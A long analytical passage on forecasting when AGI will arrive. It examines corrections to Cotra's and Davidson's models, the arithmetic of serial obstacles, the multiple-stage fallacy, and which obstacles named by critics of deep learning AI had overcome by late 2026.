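Davidson intended his figure as a starting point to combine with other evidence. Suppose that progress since 2020 was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't (again an invented number). His central 8% then becomes 47%, and his low figure of 1% becomes 9%. The base rate therefore still matters in 2026, but the 8% alone is a forecast for someone isolated from the later evidence.

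Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, compares the assumptions in Cotra's model with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured improvement was about 200%.

She said algorithms were the part she had studied least. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow one. The measured rate equals a halving every seven and a half months.

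In the rough calculation above, using the image-recognition study without Cotra's adjustment would have moved the date from about 2050 to 2044. Using the measured growth in effective computation, a factor of 10.7 a year, gives a date of about 2032. (Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's expected growth at a factor of 3.6 a year, while the 2.5 used here reflects only her rates after 2025.) In 2025, John Crox made a fuller correction using Davidson's later version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and got 2030.

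The biological comparisons drew most of the criticism but turned out to matter much less than the assumed growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the high and low anchors roughly cancel, and using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Growth rates matter more because an error in them compounds every year, while an error in an anchor shifts the date only once.

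Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late. She had underestimated the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph. But no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and scaling it up took AI much further beyond GPT-3 than he had guessed. The biggest change, around 2024, was to let models use more computation to reason before answering, which built on the existing approach. So far this counts against the view that each obstacle on the way to AGI needs a fundamentally new idea, although many smaller ideas contributed to that 200% a year.

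The corrected date of 2030 has not been tested yet. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but they have seen the same trends, so their agreement adds little evidence. The original model had put the chance of AI arriving that early below 10%. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, identified a likely reason. Cotra had entered the rates for prices and algorithms as single numbers rather than ranges. A range wide enough to include the true rate for algorithms would have made early dates much more probable in the model.

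## 2019 to 2023: the serial-obstacle argument put into numbers

Cotra and Davidson could forecast AGI without listing the obstacles to it. In 2019, LeCun described those obstacles as mountains behind mountains. His image isn't a model, but simple arithmetic shows what it implies for a forecast. The waiting times below are invented to illustrate the argument and don't predict a date.

### How long a series takes

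Suppose five obstacles stand between today's AI and AGI, and each takes four years on average to overcome. Suppose also that the waiting times are exponential, which means the chance of a solution in the next month is the same however long people have already worked on the problem.

If researchers can start on each obstacle only after clearing the one before, the average waits add up to 20 years. An exponential wait has a standard deviation equal to its average, here 4 years, so each obstacle contributes a variance of 16. The variances add up to 80, which gives a standard deviation of about 9 years for the total, so a wait of 11 or 29 years would not be surprising.

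If separate teams work on all five from the start, AGI arrives when the slowest team finishes. With five teams at work, the first success comes after 4/5 of a year on average. Four teams are then left, so the next success takes another 4/4 of a year, and so on:

4 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = about 9 years.

A forecaster who sees only two of the five obstacles, and knows that they come in series, will predict that AGI is eight years away. The chance that researchers clear all five by then is about 5%.

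Suppose each obstacle takes exactly four years and the forecaster can always see the next two. The first forecast is for year 8. In year 4 a third obstacle comes into view, and the forecast moves to year 12. In year 8 it moves to year 16. In year 12 the forecaster says year 20, which is right because only two obstacles are left. The forecaster used the same method all four times, and the three misses did not make the fourth forecast wrong.

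### When nobody knows how many remain

A more careful forecaster would allow for hidden obstacles without claiming to know their number. Suppose each obstacle has a fixed chance q of being the last. The average number still to clear is then 1/q, and the average wait is 4/q years. If q is 1/5, that gives five obstacles and 20 years, as before.

But the average wait is still 20 years after researchers clear one obstacle, or ten, because clearing an obstacle that turns out not to be the last gives the forecaster no information about the next one. An unbiased forecaster could therefore say for decades that AGI is twenty years away.

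| Assumption | Average wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five obstacles, all worked on at once | 9 years | 18% | 65% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Five obstacles in series | 20 years | 1% | 11% | 56% | 97% |
| Unknown number in series, each with a 1/5 chance of being the last | 20 years | 22% | 39% | 63% | 86% |

Not knowing the number of obstacles widens the forecast in both directions. The two serial cases have the same average, but when the number is unknown, AGI within five years is over twenty times as likely, and the chance of a wait of more than 40 years rises from 3% to 14%.

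Nobody knows q either. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k obstacles have fallen and none was the last, the chance that the next one is the last is 1/(k + 2). This is Laplace's rule again, with obstacles in place of years. The chance is 1/2 at the start, 1/7 after five obstacles and 1/12 after ten.

The chance that more than m obstacles remain is

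(k + 1)/(k + 2) × (k + 2)/(k + 3) × … × (k + m)/(k + m + 1) = (k + 1)/(k + m + 1),

which equals one half when m is k + 1. After five obstacles, the odds are even that six or fewer remain. After ten, they are even that eleven or fewer remain. So the forecaster always expects roughly as many obstacles ahead as behind, and each one that falls makes the forecast later, because it suggests a longer series.

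Starting at 1/2 is as unrealistic here as it was for calendar years. A forecaster who starts at 1/5 and uses Davidson's formula would reach 1/10 after five obstacles. More seriously, k depends on how the obstacles are divided. A historian who counts language as one obstacle would get a very different forecast from one who counts it as ten, even though the events are the same. The calculation also ignores direct evidence of how much today's AI can do.

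### When one method clears several obstacles

These estimates assume that every obstacle needs its own solution. If each solution instead has an even chance of clearing the next obstacle as well, five obstacles need three solutions on average, because the first always needs one and each of the other four needs a new one half the time. The average wait when obstacles are solved in series then falls from 20 years to 12. If one method clears all five, the wait falls to four years.

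A forecaster should therefore count the methods still needed rather than the unsolved problems. The number of methods can be much smaller, because one method can help with several problems, as learning from data did with translation and vision.

The timing of past successes is evidence about which case applies. If obstacles fall one at a time, with an average wait of four years, the chance that three or more fall in a given year is about 0.2%. Several falling close together would be strong evidence that they shared a solution, or at least that the average wait was much shorter than four years.

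### Davidson's model with several breakthroughs

Davidson extended his base-rate model by supposing that AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. Researchers work on all of them at once, each breakthrough has its own chance of being made in the first year, and AGI arrives when the last one is made. To compare this fairly with the simple model, he gave both the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years.

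Take the simple model with a first-year chance of 1/300. The chance of success within k years of the start is k/(299 + k), so it is 25% for the first hundred years. If AGI needs two breakthroughs, each must have a 50% chance over that period, which requires a first-year chance of about 1/101 for each. The chance that researchers make both is then 15.3% by 2020 and 19.8% by 2036. Since they had not made both by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

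(0.198 − 0.153) / (1 − 0.153) = about 5.4%,

compared with 4.2% in the simple model. Davidson's results for other cases are similar. Each column starts from a different first-year chance in the simple model:

| Breakthroughs needed | 1/3000 | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (the simple model) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
| Two | 0.8% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

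With the hundred-year total fixed, assuming that AGI needs more breakthroughs usually makes it more likely by 2036. The extra breakthroughs make very early success much less likely, and the lost probability has to go to later years. Davidson thought this was more realistic, since AGI surely had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957. Anyone who thinks that extra breakthroughs make AGI harder overall has to lower the hundred-year figure separately.

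He also tried a version in which the breakthroughs must come in a fixed order, with no more than one a year. The effect was the same but stronger. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stayed below the simple model's for about fifty years and then overtook it. Because the count starts in 1956, the crossover came around 2006.

These results depend on not knowing how many breakthroughs remain. In the example that requires two, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only 0.8% if researchers had made neither by 2020, and 8.9% if they had made one. The number of breakthroughs remaining therefore matters far more than the total required, and Davidson deliberately kept judgments about how many remain out of his model.

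He admitted that assuming independence was fairly unrealistic. If two problems turn out to be easy, most people would expect the third to be easier than they had thought, but in this model the first two don't change the estimate for the third.

### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest whose questions included how likely AGI was by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, and had done well in several forecasting competitions.

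They listed ten things that must all go right and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right. They then multiplied the ten estimates.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Product so far | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Not needed |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
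| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Regulation does not delay AGI past the date | 70% | 0.7% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.7% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
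| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |

The result is so low partly because the contest set a very demanding standard. AGI had to be quick and affordable to train for nearly all valuable tasks, and to do them at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work, and required the systems to be in wide use by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including the robot and a share of the training cost.

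By this standard, an AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it was expensive to run. Software that took over all driving would not count either. Doing most cognitive work is a much easier standard to meet, so 0.4% is not an estimate of the chance of AGI in that sense. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the same twenty years.

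They gave algorithms 60% because researchers had struggled for years with tasks that looked much easier than AGI. For example, a project to simulate a worm with only 302 nerve cells still could not make it crawl after a decade. They also pointed out that Waymo had not matched human drivers after 14 years. That example is now much weaker, because Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

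The second step is for AI to learn skilled work faster than people do. People learn it by trying something, seeing the result and trying again, over 20 to 30 years. A faster computer does not make a soufflé bake faster, so an AI that has to learn from one before starting the next may take as long as a human cook. If AGI needs such training and the hardware for it arrives only shortly before 2043, AGI will miss that deadline by decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw possible ways around this, including realistic simulations and many copies of an AI pooling what they learn, but gave them a 40% chance of working well enough in time.

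The lowest figure, 16%, is for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure, mainly because of new research on the complexity of single nerve cells. Matching that on 2023 hardware would have cost about $1 million an hour. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times cheaper to use within fifteen years, so most of the savings would have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain.

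They calculated the figures for disasters in a similar way. For war, they multiplied a 40% chance of a severe conflict, most likely over Taiwan, by a 75% chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline, to get a 30% chance of delay.

### Is multiplying the steps a fallacy?

The standard objection to this sort of calculation is older than the essay. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticized a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

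Yudkowsky identified three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list of stages will make almost anything look unlikely.

The third mistake can have a large effect even when every estimate looks cautious. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue, gives an example in which something with a true probability of 90% is split into 24 steps. If each step gets 95%, the product is only 29%. To reach 90%, each step needs about 99.6%, which few people would feel comfortable writing down.

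Multiplying is valid, because the chance that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. Silver's original 2% may have been reasonable, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*. His error was more likely in the later stages, where 50% was too low for a candidate who had already passed four.

Yudkowsky had also ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional. He agreed that fully imagining a world in which several unlikely steps have already succeeded is very hard. But he thought that listing the steps helps people avoid overoptimistic plans, and that businesses use the method fairly successfully to estimate how many potential customers will buy. He asked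 for more examples of its successes and failures, since two disputed cases could not settle whether it usually helps.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing alternatives can mislead people in the opposite direction. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but 10% may seem modest even for a route whose real chance is 1%.

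Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about these problems and discussed Silver's mistake. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, since the only specific technology they assumed was AGI running on semiconductor chips. They had also made the probabilities conditional, allowing, for example, for much faster construction of chip factories and greater risks of war and regulation if AGI was on its way. They applied the same method to 2100 and got 41%, which they took as evidence that the method is not bound to produce a tiny number.

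The calculation for 2100 is a weak test because most of its steps have probabilities of 90% or more, so mistakes about how they depend on one another would hardly matter. Such mistakes could matter a great deal in the calculation for 2043, where several steps are below 50%.

### Steps that depend on one another

A small example shows how much. Suppose that AGI might be easy to build or hard, with equal odds. If it is easy, each of five steps has an 80% chance of success. If it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, then, every step has a 45% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 1.8%. But the true chance that all five succeed is

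0.5 × 0.8^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = about 16%.

The correct conditional probabilities rise from 45% for the first step to 72% for the second and about 80% for each later step, because each success is evidence that AGI is easy.

The steps in the essay plausibly share causes of this kind. If AGI needs little computation, it will be cheap to run, and the world will also need fewer new chips and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for that, and said their 46% for chips would have been much lower otherwise. But they also used the same evidence, slow progress on driverless cars, against both the algorithms and the speed of learning, although weak hardware might explain some of the delay. If it does, the delay should not count fully against all three.

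By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, the first five steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, so if they do succeed, it will probably be shortly before the deadline. That leaves little time afterwards for a war or the other delays in the later steps. A war could come earlier and prevent the first five steps from succeeding, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rated the risk of war as high partly because other countries would feel threatened once AGI existed. The 70% figure for war also relies heavily on Taiwan's dominance of advanced chipmaking, which would probably shrink if production had expanded as much as the fifth step requires. They did advise readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the risk of these delays substantially.

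The list also includes five events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up, such as a government crash program. When a forecast is as low as 0.4%, even a small omission matters. If there were a 2% chance that something outside the list would bring AGI by 2043, the total would be about 2.4%, most of it from possibilities nobody had analyzed.

The most important possibility of this kind is that AI speeds up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this unlikely to matter much before AGI was already cheap. Steam engines, electricity and computers had each helped to produce more of themselves, but their effects still took decades. They also argued that research was limited by funding rather than by a shortage of clever people. Someone who disagrees with them should raise several of the ten probabilities at once.

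### What happens when the inputs change

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers and warned that it would be hard to get above 10%. The table shows three changes, each added to the ones before.

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| AGI does not need robots (60% becomes 100%) | 0.7% |
| AGI needs much less computation (running costs go from 16% to 80%, chips and electricity from 46% to 90%) | 6.5% |
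| Copies of an AI can pool what they learn (40% becomes 90%) | 15% |

The first change follows from limiting AGI to cognitive work. The second uses Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing speed. If $1 million an hour pays for 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, the 10^15 she assumed would have cost between $1 and $10 an hour in 2023, already below the limit. The 80% and 90% allow for the possibility that her estimate is too low. The third change assumes that thousands of copies can practice at the same time and share the results, so a few years of training can replace decades of individual experience.

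The final 15% still includes the original 60% for algorithms and the original 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay. Changing a single input cannot bring the total above 10%. Even certainty about running costs would raise it only to 2.5%. But one belief can affect several inputs, and believing that AGI needs much less computation multiplies the result by almost ten.

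## 2018 to 2026: which named obstacles fell, and how

The time it takes to overcome a series of obstacles depends on how many separate methods they require, and the years since 2018 provide some evidence about that number. Critics of deep learning wrote down in advance what they thought it could not do, and some proposed tests. Of the eight obstacles below, AI had largely overcome five by late 2026, one of them only in software, and the other three remained.

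### What the critics named

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made the broadest case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He complained that neural networks needed too many examples, struggled to apply what they learned to new situations, drew poor inferences and lacked background knowledge. He thought these failures all occurred because a network fits patterns in its training data, so it does well on cases like those it has seen and fails unpredictably on others. On this view, more data would make the failures rarer without removing their cause. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with the explicit symbols and rules of earlier AI.

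In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would pass fewer than three of five tests by 2029. The tests were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turning mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

Melanie Mitchell's objection is harder to test, because it concerns what test results mean. In her 2021 paper she warned against "wishful mnemonics", names such as "reading comprehension" that lead people to credit a program with a whole human ability when it has only passed one test. A person who passes a law exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, but a program that passes may not be able to.

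François Chollet, then at Google, tried to design a test that a program could not pass from memory. In his puzzles, published in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a new rule. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), a nonprofit that gives career advice, Chollet thinks the current approach to AI is fatally flawed and needs new ideas.

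In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel singled out learning on the job. A post on an online forum that year listed six basic research problems: planning tasks made up of smaller tasks, learning continually, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalizing to unfamiliar situations, and reliability. According to the post, language models had made no progress on any of them, so their scores on written tests did not show how close AGI was. On this view, AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years, and nobody could say whether it was 30 or 120 years away.

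### LeCun's missing components

The first obstacle LeCun named was self-supervised learning, and researchers have since overcome it for text by training networks to predict missing or later words. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he did not expect self-supervised learning to succeed mainly in language. He had worked on video for at least ten years, believing that a machine that could learn from video could learn everything, but video turned out to be much harder.

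A language model can give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) because its vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 tokens. But a gray picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with 256 shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for each. Much of what happens in a video also can't be predicted from what came before.

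LeCun proposes predicting less detail. The gas laws predict pressure from temperature without tracking individual molecules, and he wants a network to learn abstractions of that kind. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network learns to turn an input into an abstract description, and another learns to predict later descriptions. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the first network gives every input the same description, so the predictions are perfect but useless.

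The purpose is to build a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model could plan by searching for actions that lead to its goal, even in a new situation. LeCun argues that a pure language model cannot do this and needs training for every kind of situation. Experts can write sample answers to common questions, but they will always miss some rare ones. His 2016 list already included lasting memory.

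LeCun's position has hardened as language models have improved. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. In October 2026 he conceded that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as predictable sequences. But *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on his talk in Seoul, reports that he also said no robot can do a task without training for it and no car can drive itself everywhere, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. In late November he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

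In his talks, LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, has a good reply. People who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this data and are just as intelligent, so the quantity of data can't be what makes people intelligent.

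LeCun's claim has also become harder to test. He says systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are no longer "pure" language models. If so, he could be right about pure language models even if AGI comes from a system that most people would call a language model.

### The record by late 2026

| Obstacle | Named by | Test | By late 2026 | What overcame it |
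|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Marcus, 2018; LeCun, 2022 | Ambiguous pronouns; everyday physics | Largely overcome in text | Mostly scale |
| Multi-step reasoning | LeCun, 2016; Marcus, 2018 | Competition mathematics | Overcome | New training method |
| Abstract puzzles | Chollet, 2019 | ARC-AGI | First two versions largely solved; a harder third came out in 2026 | New training method |
| Original mathematics | Armstrong and Sotala, 2012; Marcus, 2022 | The Riemann hypothesis; computer-checked versions of human proofs | Overcome for proofs, not for new theories | New training method and heavy computation |
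| Long autonomous tasks | LeCun, 2022 | Software work lasting hours or days | Largely overcome in software | New training method and better tools |
| Learning on the job | Patel, 2025 | A video editor that knows its employer's taste after six months | Not overcome | |
| Learning from little data | Marcus, 2018 | Learning a skill from as few examples as a person needs | Not overcome, sometimes bypassed | |
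| Acting in the physical world | LeCun and Marcus, 2022 | Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not overcome | |

Armstrong and Sotala offered the Riemann hypothesis only as an example of insight, not as a test for AI.

### Common sense

Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators became the model for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that its designers hoped would require common sense. By 2019 language models were solving more than 90% of them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Marcus co-wrote, later acknowledged this but argued that the puzzles could be solved without common sense.

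LeCun offered another test on Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If an object is on a table and someone pushes the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. OpenAI's models were passing this test within about a year, without the kind of world model he wanted. They were still trained to predict the next token, and the main changes were larger networks and more text.

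One example doesn't show that a model understands physics, and models continued to make strange mistakes. But critics had expected whole categories of everyday knowledge to be out of reach, and the remaining problem was closer to one of reliability, as with driverless cars.

### Reasoning and abstract puzzles

In 2023 LeCun argued mathematically that language models should fail at long chains of reasoning. If each step has a chance e of an error that the model cannot undo, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a model would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

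The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes. If it corrects 99 out of 100, the effective error rate is 0.01%, and it completes 1,000 steps 90% of the time.

Models learned to do this through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model of this kind, in September 2024.

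Marcus was not persuaded. In June 2025 he welcomed an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which such models solved small versions of puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi but failed completely on larger ones, even when given the procedure. Critics replied that some of the answers were too long for the models to write out. The study may have found a real weakness, but it was a poor predictor of the models' progress in mathematics over the next eighteen months.

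The ARC-AGI puzzles are the clearest case of scale doing little. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. Four years later GPT-4o, which took far more computation to train, scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 87.5% on an expensive setting. This fits LeCun's claim that some obstacles need new ideas, although the new idea was used with the same kind of network and arrived only eighteen months after GPT-4.

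Chollet's group released a harder version in March 2025. The standard o3 scored about 3% on it, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% in February 2026. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. People could finish all of them, while the best models at the time scored under 1%.

In a 2025 study of simpler puzzles in the same style, Mitchell and her colleagues asked models and people to state the rule they had used. The best models matched people's scores, but they relied on accidental features of the grids, instead of the intended idea, more often than people did. High scores therefore overstated how well the models had grasped the concepts, as Mitchell had warned they might.

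### Original mathematics

The change in mathematics was faster and larger. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes it year by year. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. In October an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

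In the same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is to solve. Many other results in computer science depended on that assumption. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, noted that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, 14 years after Armstrong and Sotala chose it as their example.

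AI has probably also passed one of Marcus's five tests. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. Marcus had asked for arbitrary proofs and this was only one, but few proofs are harder.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Proving theorems turned out not to require everything that mathematicians do. This matters for forecasts because a machine can overcome an obstacle and still lack abilities that people assumed it would need.

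### Long tasks

LeCun had listed planning among the missing components. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, conceded that in July 2025 AI still struggled with long-term memory and consistent planning, for example when playing Pokémon. A month earlier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that AI could not match a software engineer given three hours. By November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours on its tasks, which mostly involve software.

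This contradicts the 2025 claim that language models had made no progress on planning, since nobody can finish a day's programming without dividing it into smaller tasks. It is less clear how far this applies outside programming. Patel's test was whether an AI could do his business's taxes, which meant finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the form. In June 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, expected this by the end of 2026, while Patel gave even odds for 2028. He argued that companies had little data on people using computers, and that an AI might have to work for two hours before anybody could tell whether it had done the task right.

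### Learning on the job

A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. It can use what it reads during a session, but keeps none of it afterwards unless someone saves it. Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated their work five out of ten. After he rewrote several of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions became good, but it lost that improvement when the session ended. His human editors improved steadily by noticing what worked.

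One remedy is for the model to leave notes for its next session. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom tries once, fails and writes advice for the next.

In a reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt argued that the problem was smaller than it looked. He said people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. He also thought something else was holding AI back in most jobs.

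The obstacle remained seventeen months later. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

Researchers are trying several ways to make AI systems learn continually. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company to build agents that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable". A world model built by LeCun and colleagues at New York University is still far from being able to learn a job, but it can adjust while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces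 world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

### Learning from little data

Patel suspects that models struggle to learn on the job because they need so many examples. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much.

Larger networks learn more from each example, so scale might seem to be the answer. Patel uses a well-known formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study (2022) to show why it is not. If N is the number of adjustable numbers in a network and D is the amount of training data, the model's prediction error is roughly

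a fixed minimum + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where A and B are constants. When a company divides its computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the total error any worse. That allows D to shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Closing a gap of at least 50,000 would take a different way of learning.

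But companies can often avoid the problem. They train a model once and use it billions of times, so even very inefficient training is worthwhile for any task that many people need done. They pay experts in law, finance and many other fields to produce training examples. This works less well for jobs full of unfamiliar problems, which nobody can prepare for.

### Acting in the physical world

The same weakness may explain much of the delay in robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arm itself is good enough for a lot of useful work. But AI trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one.

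In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel's introduction to a debate held that November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed in 2027, and AI to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, so he is not an extreme optimist.

AGI, as defined here, covers only cognitive work, so it doesn't require a robot cook. The physical world is an obstacle to AGI only if office work, science or management requires the understanding that LeCun thinks text cannot provide. The results in mathematics and programming show that a good deal of cognitive work doesn't require it.

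### The case that obstacles fall quickly

In 2023 staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote that they could think of no remaining obstacle that would take more than six months of effort to remove. They saw a significant chance of AGI within five years. One reader doubted that even a third of the researchers at the leading companies would agree. Another predicted no AGI for twenty years because AI could not handle unfamiliar situations, and gave driverless cars as the example.

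The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a more cautious argument from the field's record. For decades computers could hardly tell a cat from a car, until a neural network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals in 2012. Computers were weak at Go until AlphaGo won in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess. In 2019 computers struggled to talk coherently, but in 2020 GPT-3 could write passable news articles. More insights like those behind these systems may be necessary, but many more people are now looking for them.

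A list of successes leaves out the obstacles that remained. Researchers failed to give machines common sense from the 1950s until about 2020, and Lenat's staff spent decades of that time working on the problem.

Conjecture's estimate of six months was also too short. The first ARC-AGI puzzles were solved six months after Chollet and a partner announced a large prize for them, but they had been public for five years. The second set took about eleven months, and learning on the job remains unsolved after well over a year of effort by companies that would profit enormously from it. Still, for the five obstacles that fell, Conjecture's estimate was closer than forecasts of decades.

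### Why Patel changed his mind

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought AGI would come either this decade or much later, because the computing power used for training was growing more than fourfold a year and could not keep up that pace after 2030. That October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. "It just feels like a decade to me," he said. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that companies were laboriously training models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a humanlike learner were close.

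By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, and thought it plausible as early as 2027. He meant AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away.

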